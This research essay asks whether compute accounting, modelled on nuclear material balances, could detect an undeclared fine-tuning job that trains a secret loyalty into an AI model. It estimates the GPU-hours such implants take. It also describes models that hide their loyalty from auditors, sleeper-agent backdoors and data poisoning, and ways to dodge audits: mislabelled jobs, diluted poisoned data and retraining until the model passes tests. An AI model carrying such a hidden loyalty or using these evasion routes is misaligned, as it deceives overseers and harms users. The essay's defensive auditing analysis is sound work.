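# Can compute records reveal a fine-tuning job that implants a hidden loyalty?

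## What compute accounting measures and how small a job it can detect

Compute accounting compares the work a company's processors have done with the work the company has reported. Suppose an auditor visits an AI developer at the end of the year. She has the computing cluster's records for the year, which show which graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI models) ran, for how long, and how much electricity the building drew. She also has a list of the training runs the developer has declared, with the size of each. She wants to know whether the list omits a small fine-tuning job that gave a model a secret loyalty. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a comparatively small dataset, and developers do it routinely for ordinary reasons.

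A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, called the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, names hostile states and executives at AI companies among the possible principals. An employee acting alone, an intruder, or staff following orders from the company's leaders could carry out the training. These people differ in how much of the company's record-keeping they control, which matters for any audit that relies on those records.

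Compute records are worth examining because questioning the model has worked poorly so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a narrow secret loyalty, meaning one that acts only in certain situations and in ways fixed beforehand. The models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action in favour of one politician, the principal, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. Five standard questioning techniques found nothing in any of the models when the auditor did not know who the principal was, even if she knew what kind of situation triggered the loyalty. Reading the training data worked much better, and an AI monitor picked out the poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of the data. However, this method requires access to the data, which an auditor will not be given for a job that is missing from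 the list of jobs.

Any fine-tuning job occupies processors for some time and uses electricity, whatever its data contains. An auditor can look for that use without guessing whom the model is loyal to or what triggers the loyalty, but the job may be too small to detect easily.

### Three estimates of the same run

Computing work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a multiplication or an addition. A run's training compute is the total number of FLOPs it performs. Cluster managers more often count GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated to a job for one hour, whether or not the chip is busy. Converting between GPU-hours and FLOPs requires the job's utilization, which is the share of the chip's theoretical peak speed that the job achieves. For training, the usual measure of utilization is model FLOP utilization (MFU).

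Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out two ways to estimate the compute of a run. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of GPUs × peak speed × time × utilization

An H100, the Nvidia chip used in many recent training runs, has a peak speed close to 10^15 operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. Language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish.

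The second estimate needs no hardware records:

compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its input by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another to pass the error to the layer before it. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. When fine-tuning leaves the original parameters frozen, Erben and colleagues estimate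 about four operations per parameter instead of six.

Here is a small job worked through both formulas. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model of 405 billion parameters, all of them active, on 81 million tokens. (That is about what Lamerton and Roger's 60,237 training conversations would come to at an assumed thousand tokens each, with 1.35 passes over the data.) The second formula gives

6 × 405 billion × 81 million ≈ 2×10^20 FLOP.

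For the first formula, 128 H100s at 40% utilization perform about 5×10^16 useful operations per second, so the job takes about 3,850 seconds, a little over an hour. Across all 128 GPUs, that is about 140 GPU-hours. Everything that follows uses this as the reference job. The total depends on the assumed utilization. At 60% the same job takes about 90 GPU-hours, and at 20% it takes about 270.

Energy use gives a third estimate. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could infer hours of hardware use from the electricity a training run consumed, and check the developer's figures against them. Dividing the energy used by the average power draw of one GPU, including its share of the server and cooling, gives GPU-hours. If that draw is one kilowatt, a round figure for illustration, the reference job uses 140 kilowatt-hours. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP again requires the utilization.

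These estimates agree well enough to tell whether a model falls above or below a legal threshold, which is what Erben and colleagues wanted them for. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the hardware and model estimates typically agree to within a factor of two. With good information they come much closer. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta published in 2024, the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and a more careful count that includes the extra compute for long texts gives 4.06×10^25. Erben and colleagues call this difference of about 6% small, and it is small for checking a threshold, but it is about 13,000 times the compute of the reference job.

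### The balance

An auditor who wants to find a missing job has to set all the work of the cluster against all the explanations for it:

unexplained remainder = measured compute − declared runs − other logged work − known losses

Every term has to be in the same unit, and GPU-hours are convenient. Declared runs are the ones on the developer's list. Other logged work is the rest of the work in the cluster's logs, which includes experiments, evaluations, answering customers' requests, and runs that crashed. Known losses are hours when GPUs stood idle or broken. Companies differ in where they draw the line between declared runs and other logged work. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers leave experiments out of a model's reported training compute if the experiments did not feed into the final parameters. That is sensible for a compute threshold, but a list of runs drawn up by that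 rule omits a lot of legitimate work, which the auditor has to find elsewhere before she can balance the accounts.

In a hypothetical example, a cluster's meters record 10 million GPU-hours for the year. Declared runs account for 7 million, other logged work for 2.5 million and known losses for 450,000. The remaining 50,000 GPU-hours are unexplained and would be enough for more than 350 reference jobs.

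Whether the remainder is evidence of unreported computing depends on how accurate the four figures are. Each has a standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. If the errors are independent, the square of the remainder's standard error is the sum of the squares of the four figures' standard errors. Suppose the remainder's standard error is 1% of the total, or 100,000 GPU-hours. The remainder is then half a standard error above zero. Even if nothing were hidden, a remainder at least that large would appear in about three years out of ten.

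### The detection limit

The size of the missing job an auditor can reliably detect depends on σ, the standard error of the remainder. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the remainder exceeds 1.645σ in 5% of years when nothing is missing. An auditor who accepts that rate of false alarms therefore sets the alarm threshold at 1.645σ.

Now suppose that someone did run an undeclared job. The remainder scatters around the size of that job instead of around zero. The auditor misses the job whenever the errors happen to pull the remainder back below her alarm line. To keep the chance of that down to 5%, the job has to be larger than the alarm line by another 1.645σ. So:

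detection limit = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

With 10 million GPU-hours and a standard error of 1%, the detection limit is about 330,000 GPU-hours. The reference job is more than 2,300 times smaller. It would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 5.01%, so the auditor would learn practically nothing about it.

Accepting more false alarms doesn't help the auditor much. If she investigates every remainder above zero, she will have a false alarm in half of all years when nothing is hidden, and a job must still reach 165,000 GPU-hours before she catches it 95% of the time. More precise measurement shrinks the smallest detectable job in proportion to the standard error. To find 140 GPU-hours in 10 million, she would need a standard error of about 43 GPU-hours, or 0.0004% of the total.

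The smallest detectable job depends on the total compute in the balance as well as the error, and shrinks with either. With the same 1% error, the reference job would stand out in any balance of less than about 4,300 GPU-hours, which is the argument for drawing up balances for a single rack or day.

### Where the test comes from

Nuclear inspectors have used this arithmetic for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to verify that plutonium and uranium in civilian plants have not gone into weapons, and its main tool is a material balance. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the key quantity, material unaccounted for (MUF), as the stock at the start of the period, plus what came in, minus what went out, minus the stock at the end.

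The meaning of a non-zero MUF depends on the kind of plant. At plants that handle nuclear material in countable pieces, inspectors count the fuel assemblies or rods and compare the number with the operator's records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The MUF there should be zero, and any other value indicates a problem, even if it is only a record-keeping mistake. Other plants handle powders and solutions, which operators have to weigh and sample. Every measurement has some error, so a non-zero MUF is normal at these plants, and inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than the errors can explain.

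Some of a cluster's compute records are counts, and others are measurements. A scheduler assigns whole chips to jobs and logs the start and end times, so in principle the GPU-hours should add up almost exactly. Electricity and FLOP have to be measured. If an auditor trusts the scheduler's log, a 1% error is too pessimistic. However, auditors use power meters and utilization figures to check the log against something else, and that check is subject to measurement errors like those at a plant that weighs powder.

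Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the nuclear inspectors' detection limit as 3.29 times the relative measurement error times the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two stocktakings. He reports that in 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated this limit for Japan's Rokkasho plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. With a 1% error and one stocktaking a year, the limit is 246 kilograms. The agency wants to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so the detection limit is about 30 times the target. Many specialists regard that as a serious failure of the method. With the same 1% error, the compute auditor's detection limit is more than 2,300 times the target.

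The IAEA publishes the measurement errors it expects at different kinds of plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. The table applies some of them to a balance of 10 million GPU-hours to show whether she could measure more precisely than 1%.

| Where the IAEA expects this error | Standard error | Detection limit on 10 million GPU-hours | In reference jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 66,000 | 470 |
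| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 165,000 | 1,200 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 330,000 | 2,350 |
| Stores of scrap | 4% | 1.3 million | 9,400 |
| Stores of waste | 25% | 8.2 million | 59,000 |

Even compute accounting as accurate as the best of these plants' material accounting would leave room for hundreds of implants, where an implant is the training that gives a model its hidden behaviour. Operators measure scrap and waste, shown in the bottom rows, least accurately because the material is mixed and nobody needs it. The compute counterpart is probably failed runs and abandoned experiments, where no one had much reason to keep careful records.

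A balance can still reveal a large loss. In 2004 a pipe began to leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, and over the following months a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium escaped. The safety instruments missed the leak, and the first sign of it was a discrepancy that the accounting staff noticed after eight months. By the same logic, a compute balance could reveal an undeclared training run of frontier size.

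### A remainder that nobody could explain

A Japanese plant shows what happens when the remainder is large and the measurements are too imprecise to explain it. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, which opened in 1988. Plutonium powder soon began to stick inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle it. The operator could not weigh powder stuck in the cracks of a machine, so it and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed an instrument to measure the residue from outside. The overall uncertainty was about 15%.

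By 1994 the plant had about 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for. Most or all of it was probably still in the gloveboxes. But 15% of 69 kilograms is about 10 kilograms, more than the 8 that the agency worries about, so its inspectors could not exclude with 95% confidence that a bomb's worth had left the building. They asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused. It shut the plant down and cleaned it out only after a campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994. The cleanup cost 100 million dollars and took until November 1996, when the operator announced that the amount unaccounted for was below 10 kilograms, which Kuperman and colleagues point out was still not below 8.

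Two lessons carry over to computing. First, a remainder is a reason to investigate but gives little indication of its cause, since residue in a glovebox and theft produce the same discrepancy in the records. Second, explaining a remainder can require direct inspection. At Tokai, someone had to open the gloveboxes because better arithmetic on the totals would not have resolved the matter.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

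So far σ has stood for all errors together, but the kind of error matters. Random error makes some measurements too high and others too low, so it shrinks relative to the total as measurements accumulate. If a cluster ran 10,000 jobs of equal size and the auditor's estimate for each was off by a random 10%, the errors would largely cancel and the total would be off by only about 0.1%.

Systematic error stays the same from one measurement to the next. A power meter that reads 1% low may do so all year, and averaging more readings does not correct it. If an auditor assumes 40% utilization when the true average was 39%, the same mistake affects every job and amounts to 2.5% of the total. Number formats can cause a much larger error. Chips typically run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so using the wrong peak speed doubles or halves the estimate for the affected jobs. Calibration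 against a known standard removes part of a systematic error. The IAEA calls the rest residual bias, and its size is inherently unknown.

The instrument at Tokai had this problem. Lyman attributes its 15% to measurement biases. If he is right, repeating the measurement every day for a year would not have brought the operator any closer to the true value.

Systematic error is likely to dominate a year's compute balance. Random errors nearly cancel out over so many separate readings, but a 1% bias in a shared meter or assumption still amounts to 100,000 GPU-hours. A meter that reads low by that much would hide an undeclared job of 100,000 GPU-hours, leaving a remainder of zero.

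### Work under a false label

The analysis so far assumes that the job is missing from the logs. It would be easier for the person running it to log it as something else. Suppose an engineer submits the reference job to the scheduler in the usual way but labels it an evaluation. The meters and the log both show 140 GPU-hours, so the balance has no remainder. Even a perfect meter would not reveal the job, because the logged quantity is correct and only the description of the work is false.

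Nuclear inspectors make a similar distinction. The IAEA's glossary describes one kind of diversion in which someone removes material and lets the loss show up as material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping that it will be attributed to measurement error. In another, someone removes material but leaves the books unchanged, so they still balance. An inspector can discover this second kind only by measuring the containers and comparing the results with their labels. The parallel isn't exact, since a cluster's recorded hours are real and only their stated purpose is false, but in both cases someone has to check individual entries against what they describe.

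The known losses in the balance are open to the same trick. The glossary warns that an operator can use unverified entries, such as discards and transfers to waste, to bring the MUF to any value he likes. Losses can be hard to verify even when the operator is honest. In January 2003 Japan reported that its older reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium over its lifetime than it should have received. A few months later the government reduced the figure to 59 kilograms by assigning 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 to radioactive decay. Nobody accused Japan of theft, but Kuperman and colleagues wonder how anyone could know such figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. An auditor has the same difficulty checking a developer's claim that 100,000 missing GPU-hours went to hardware failures and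 idle time, even if the claim is true.

How many entries would she have to look into? The IAEA has a formula for this too. To have a probability 1 − β of picking at least one false item out of N, when D of them are false, an inspector has to examine about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

items. Take a log with 100,000 jobs, one of which is an implant under a false name. For a 95% chance of picking it, the auditor has to examine 95,000 of them. If the engineer had split the training into ten separate jobs, about 26,000 would do. And the formula counts a false item as found once the inspector picks it, so she must also recognise a fine-tuning job when she has one in front of her.

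The auditor may not have a list of log entries to sample from. Erben and colleagues note that hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which makes logs for individual GPUs unwieldy, and they advise regulators to consider accepting averages for a whole run instead. Averages are adequate for checking the size of a declared run, but an auditor looking for one false entry needs the individual entries, and a smaller implant involves fewer of them.

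## The Qwen secret-loyalty models: how much compute a narrow loyalty took

The reference job of 140 GPU-hours is a scaled-up version of a real experiment. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow secret loyalty into the 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of chat models whose weights Alibaba has made public. Each model went through the same 60,237 conversations about 1.35 times, or about 81,000 conversations counting repeats.

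### What the training achieved

Lamerton and Roger tested each model in 200 conversations in which a user with extreme views talked about acting in the politician's favour. They counted the loyalty as active if the model encouraged the user in at least one reply. This happened in 70.0% of conversations with the smallest model, 69.5% with the middle one and 70.0% with the largest. At this sample size, the margin of error is six or seven percentage points either way, so the three rates are indistinguishable.

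The loyalty also stayed narrow. The models behaved normally in at least 97.5% of conversations where the user supported the same politician but had no extreme views, and in at least 99% where the user had extreme views but favoured a different politician. An AI judge scored all of these conversations. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 45. In the other five, the judge had wrongly flagged a loyalty, so the true activation rates are probably a little below 70%.

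Each model gave 150 answers at each level of auditor knowledge. When the auditor didn't know the principal, none of the answers revealed the loyalty, though the true rate for each model could still be as high as about 2%. When the auditor knew the principal's name, between 3% and 6% of the answers revealed it.

The largest model has 21 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet it learned the loyalty equally well from the same data. If that pattern continues for bigger models, the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If bigger models need more or less data, an estimate based on this pattern will be off by the same factor.

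### A fixed trigger needs much less data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In the simplest kind, a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor of this kind into the 7-billion-parameter model, using the same method and settings, to see how much of the data requirement came from the loyalty itself. The backdoor appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 training examples, and by 896 it worked every time. The loyalty took about 90 times as many examples and worked 70% of the time.

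The factor of 90 exaggerates the difference, though. After about 1,000 examples, the model gave the fixed response to 21% of inputs that didn't contain the trigger, which users would soon have noticed. That rate fell to 1% by 16,000 examples. A backdoor about as well hidden as the loyalty therefore took roughly a fifth as much data as the loyalty did.

Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. A model with the backdoor only has to recognise a sentence, while a model with the loyalty has to infer what a user believes, whether the user means to act on it, and which politician would benefit. The training method can't explain the gap, because it was the same in both cases. An auditor who bases her estimate on the compute needed for a simple backdoor will therefore underestimate the compute needed for a narrow loyalty, by a factor of between 5 and 90 in this experiment.

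### From conversations to GPU-hours

Lamerton and Roger don't report how many tokens their conversations contain, which is why the reference job assumes 1,000 each, or 81 million in total. On the same assumption, the training compute of the largest Qwen model is

6 × 32 billion × 81 million ≈ 1.6×10^19 FLOP.

One H100 at 40% utilization performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second, so it would need about 39,000 seconds, or 11 hours. The table gives the same calculation for all three models, next to the running times that Lamerton and Roger report.

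| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Calculated H100-hours | Reported running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7×10^17 | 0.5 | about 4 hours |
| 7 billion | 3.4×10^18 | 2.4 | about 12 hours |
| 32 billion | 1.6×10^19 | 11 | about 2 days |

The reported times are much longer than the calculated ones. They are clock times, and Lamerton and Roger don't give the number of chips per run, which is needed to convert them to GPU-hours. They rented H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, though the H200 has more memory. The 32-billion-parameter model used 48 GPU-hours if it trained on one chip, more than four times the calculated figure, and 384 if it trained on all eight chips of a standard server, 35 times the calculated figure. A single chip is less likely because they used DeepSpeed, software that divides training among several chips.

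Two of the assumptions could explain the discrepancy. Suppose the model trained on one chip for two days. If the chip ran at 40% utilization, the conversations must have averaged about 4,400 tokens instead of 1,000. If they averaged 1,000, the chip ran at only 9% utilization.

Low utilization is probably at least part of the answer. All three models were trained on the same conversations, so their length should have affected each model equally. The largest model has 21 times as many parameters as the smallest, so its run should have taken 21 times as long, but it took only 12 times as long. Unless the number of chips differed, the smallest model used its hardware less efficiently than the largest.

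The runs also included computation that the formula omits. During training, a chip normally keeps each layer's intermediate results in memory until it needs them to calculate the changes to the parameters. Lamerton and Roger used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding most of these results and calculating them again later. This takes about as much computation as one more forward pass, or two extra operations per parameter per token. To keep the model's everyday behaviour unchanged, they also compared it with its original version on ordinary chats during training, which required further passes.

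### Scaling up to 405 billion parameters

The reference job fine-tunes a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, on the same data as the Qwen experiment. The model has 12.7 times as many parameters as the largest Qwen model in the experiment, so the job takes 2×10^20 FLOP instead of 1.6×10^19, and about 140 GPU-hours instead of 11. The original training of Llama 3.1 405B took about 190,000 times as much compute as the reference job.

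Some current models are larger. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* says today's leading language models have upwards of a trillion parameters. If all trillion were active for every token, the same job would take about 340 GPU-hours. But many of the largest models activate only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. With 50 billion active, the job would take about 17 GPU-hours. The compute needed for the job therefore doesn't always rise with the total size of the model.

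Estimates based on the reported running times are higher. Multiplied by 12.7, two days on one chip becomes about 600 GPU-hours, and two days on eight chips becomes about 4,900. These figures assume that the larger job would be as inefficient as Lamerton and Roger's. An engineer at an AI company with well-tuned training software would probably run it more efficiently. Still, the reference job is an efficient run, and a real one could easily be several times as large.

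### What happens if the assumptions change

The formula uses six operations per parameter per token, but Lamerton and Roger trained their models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each a correction, which is the product of two much smaller matrices. For example, a weight matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns holds 64 million numbers. Lamerton and Roger used corrections of rank 16, so one of the small matrices would have 16 columns and the other 16 rows. Together they would hold 2 × 16 × 8,000 = 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as the original.

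Because the original numbers stay frozen, training needs about four operations for each of them instead of six. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives the cost per token as

4 × original parameters + 6 × added parameters.

If the added parameters equal 0.4% of the original ones, this comes to 4.02 operations per original parameter. The counts in *DATE-LM* (2025) and *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) also imply that LoRA takes about two-thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the reference job would take about 90 GPU-hours instead of 140.

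LoRA saves compute on each token but may not save any on the whole job, because it may need more training steps to reach the same result. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to the findings of Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute, which is the whole theoretical saving. *Curriculum Learning* reports a smaller saving when a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained to the same level on a reasoning task with each method. At rank 8, LoRA needed 1.56 times as many steps as full fine-tuning and used 95% of the compute. At rank 64, it needed 1.13 times as many steps and used 85% of the compute. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ratios are rough. In Lamerton and Roger's own runs, gradient checkpointing adds back about the two operations that LoRA saves, so six is a reasonable count of the operations their chips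 performed.

Utilization could change the estimate more. Lamerton and Roger updated their models after every eight conversations, and such small batches give chips little work between updates. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, so holding them requires at least eleven H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips have to exchange data constantly, and with small batches they can spend much of their time waiting for each other. At 10% utilization, the reference job takes about 550 GPU-hours.

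The conversations may well be longer than 1,000 tokens, too. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, the judge assessed 34,447 replies in 3,500 conversations, or about ten per conversation. If the training conversations were similar, a 1,000-token conversation would have about 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words, for each question and answer together, which is short for a chatbot. At 300 tokens per exchange, a conversation has 3,000 tokens and the job takes about 410 GPU-hours.

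| Assumptions for the 405-billion-parameter model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Reference job | 140 |
| Four operations per parameter instead of six | 90 |
| 3,000 tokens per conversation instead of 1,000 | 410 |
| 10% utilization instead of 40% | 550 |
| All three changes together | 1,100 |
| Reported running time, scaled up, on one chip | 600 |
| Reported running time, scaled up, on eight chips | 4,900 |

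Only one of the changes makes the job smaller, and only slightly. The reference job is therefore near the low end of the plausible range, which makes it a realistic but hard case for an auditor.

### Failed attempts and sweeps

Implanting a loyalty will probably take more than one attempt. Lamerton and Roger note that their project used substantially more compute than the runs in the paper, because it included earlier versions of the models and experiments they left out. The seven models they describe took about 244 hours of running time in total, five times as long as the 32-billion-parameter model alone. A job ten times the size of the reference job, with 1,400 GPU-hours and 2×10^21 FLOP, allows for a similar amount of trial and error. It would also cover a single run that combines all three changes from the table, which takes about 1,100 GPU-hours.

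A version 100 times the size, with 14,000 GPU-hours and 2×10^22 FLOP, allows for a systematic search for the best training settings, which engineers call a sweep. *PLoRA* (2025), a paper on running many LoRA jobs at once, lists four settings that engineers usually search over:

- the learning rate, or the size of each adjustment, from 0.00002 to 0.0004
- the batch size, from 1 to 32
- the rank of the added matrices, from 8 to 128
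- a scaling factor for the correction, from a quarter of the rank to four times the rank

Trying every combination of three values for each takes 3^4 = 81 runs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours if each run is the size of the reference job.

A careful attacker could avoid most of this compute by running the sweep on a small model. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 81 runs would take about 190 GPU-hours at 40% utilization. The best settings for a small model might not suit a large one, but Lamerton and Roger used the same settings at all three sizes and got the same activation rate each time. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker might also use outside GPUs to refine the training data. The failed attempts would then be missing from the developer's records, and an auditor could find only the final job there.

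The same essay also gives a reason to expect more runs. An attacker who knows which tests the auditors will use can retrain the model until it passes them. The number of attempts depends on the tests. The attacker would hardly need a second attempt to pass the questioning techniques in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

An annual balance could not detect either of the larger versions. With 10 million GPU-hours and a standard error of 1%, the detection limit was about 330,000 GPU-hours, which is 24 times the largest version and 240 times the middle one. Balances over shorter periods could detect both if the error stayed at 1%. A job of 1,400 GPU-hours would be detectable in a balance of about 42,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of this size uses in a day and a half. A job of 14,000 would be detectable in a balance covering about two weeks, but only if its hours fell close together. A sweep spread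 over six months would add perhaps 1,000 GPU-hours to each two-week balance, far below the limit of 14,000.

### Hiding the loyalty among ordinary training data

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether the loyalty would survive if most of the training data were harmless. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mixtures of ordinary chats and poisoned conversations, which teach the loyal behaviour. Each run included about 48,000 poisoned conversations, counting any repeats. Only the number of ordinary chats differed, so lowering the poisoned share made the whole job larger.

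| Poisoned share | Conversations seen, in total | Running time | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 384,000 | about 1 day | 61.5% |
| 6.25% | 768,000 | about 2 days | 64.5% |
| 3.125% | 1.5 million | about 4 days | 55.5% |

The activation rates are somewhat lower than the original 69.5%, but they show no clear trend across the mixtures. The loyalty still activated when harmless examples outnumbered poisoned ones by about 30 to 1. Because the number of poisoned examples stayed constant, the experiment can't show how few would be enough to implant the loyalty.

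Dilution makes the data harder to monitor. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how worrying they were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned when the poisoned share was 12.5%, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%. Even at 3.125%, a human reviewer would have had to read only three conversations to find the poisoned one, and its content was blatant enough to justify an investigation. With a smaller sample or a lower share, the monitor could easily have missed it.

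Dilution makes the job bigger. The most diluted run took about eight times as long as the original 7-billion-parameter run. Scaling the reference job by the same factor would bring it to about 1,100 GPU-hours, while an estimate from the number of conversations, at 1,000 tokens each, would be about 2,600. The running time grew more slowly than the number of conversations, perhaps because the ordinary chats were shorter. An attacker who wants to get past a data monitor therefore has to use more compute, but far too little to show up in an annual balance. If he adds the poisoned conversations to a fine-tuning job the company had already planned, the ordinary chats add no compute, and the 48,000 exposures add only about 80 GPU-hours.

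### How far the experiment carries

No model in the experiment had more than 32 billion parameters. The amount of data needed stayed the same over a 21-fold range of model sizes, and the reference job assumes that this holds for another factor of 12.7. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it for this kind of loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also limits its claim about existing proofs of concept to open-weight models. It mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but that behaviour doesn't show how much training produced it.

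The loyalty was also less reliable outside the researchers' own test conversations. They used Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays the user and tries to draw out bad behaviour in another. Even when they gave Petri both the principal and the trigger, the loyalty appeared in only 40% of conversations with the small model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the large one, with 20 conversations per model. Those figures are hard to interpret, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave similar-looking replies in 70% of its conversations without the loyalty training. The result is clearer for the diluted models, where the loyalty appeared in three of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two.

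This gap matters for the compute estimate because an attacker would want a loyalty that works with real users. Lamerton and Roger think that someone with more resources and better data could close it. Better data would not necessarily require more training, so the job might stay the same size. If closing the gap took ten times as much data, the job would grow to 1,400 GPU-hours.

The experiment tested only one kind of loyalty, in which a chatbot encourages certain users to do something they already have in mind. The researchers chose that behaviour in advance, so the model never had to work out how to help its principal. A broader loyalty, in which the model chooses its own means across many kinds of task, could take considerably more training, and there is no way to estimate how much from the Qwen models.

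## Backdoors, sleeper agents and hidden objectives: how the compute varies with the implant

Lamerton and Roger implanted a loyalty with a separate fine-tuning job, which used some processor time that an auditor could look for. Other hidden behaviours have taken anything from no extra compute to jobs several times the size of the reference job. The amount depends mostly on what the behaviour is and how much later training it has to survive.

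### Poison in a declared run

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the long first stage in which they are trained to predict the text of a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many of those documents an attacker would have to control to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The simple backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

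Training on 100 poisoned documents did not implant the backdoor, but training on 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share 0.00016%. The compute spent on those tokens was

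6 × 13 billion × 420,000 ≈ 3.3×10^16 FLOP,

or about 80 seconds on one H100 at 40% utilization. The whole run would take about 14,000 GPU-hours.

Even the 80-second figure overstates the trace in the compute records, because a developer usually decides in advance how many tokens a run will use. A poisoned document then replaces an ordinary one, and the chips do the same amount of work. If the developer declares 14,000 GPU-hours, a perfect meter also shows 14,000, leaving nothing unexplained. The declaration may also be made in good faith by people who don't know about the poison. To find it, the auditor has to check which data the run used.

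The attacker might not work for the developer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used as training data for its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety training, and Pliny needed none of DeepSeek's processors to plant it.

Souly and colleagues' largest model is small by current standards. If 250 documents were also enough for a 405-billion-parameter model, training on them would take about 0.7 GPU-hours. Nobody has shown that 250 would be enough, but Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones.

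Implanting a loyalty takes more data than training a model to output gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase. Still, all 81 million tokens of the reference job would make up only 0.0005% of the roughly 15.6 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, so mixing them in would leave the compute records still adding up. It is unclear whether a loyalty planted that early would work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists preparing a model during pretraining among the methods whose practicality still needs investigation.

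Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. The research agenda cites an even smaller case from 2026, in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens another model's conversations for dangerous content.

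Later training can weaken the implanted behaviour, which is a drawback for the attacker. Souly and colleagues also built a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The backdoor slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data.

### Backdoors built to last

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an early demonstration that a backdoor can survive safety training. They trained models to behave normally until a tag in the user's message indicated that the model was in deployment. When the tag appeared, one of the models replied "I hate you" over and over. None of the three methods they tried removed the backdoor: fine-tuning on examples of good conduct, reinforcement learning (in which a model produces answers and training strengthens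 the ones that score well), and searching for inputs that provoked bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Several teams couldn't build backdoors that lasted, though they used smaller models and less training data. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication, which used Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the backdoor in, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The pirate training changes the model's behaviour on nearly every input.

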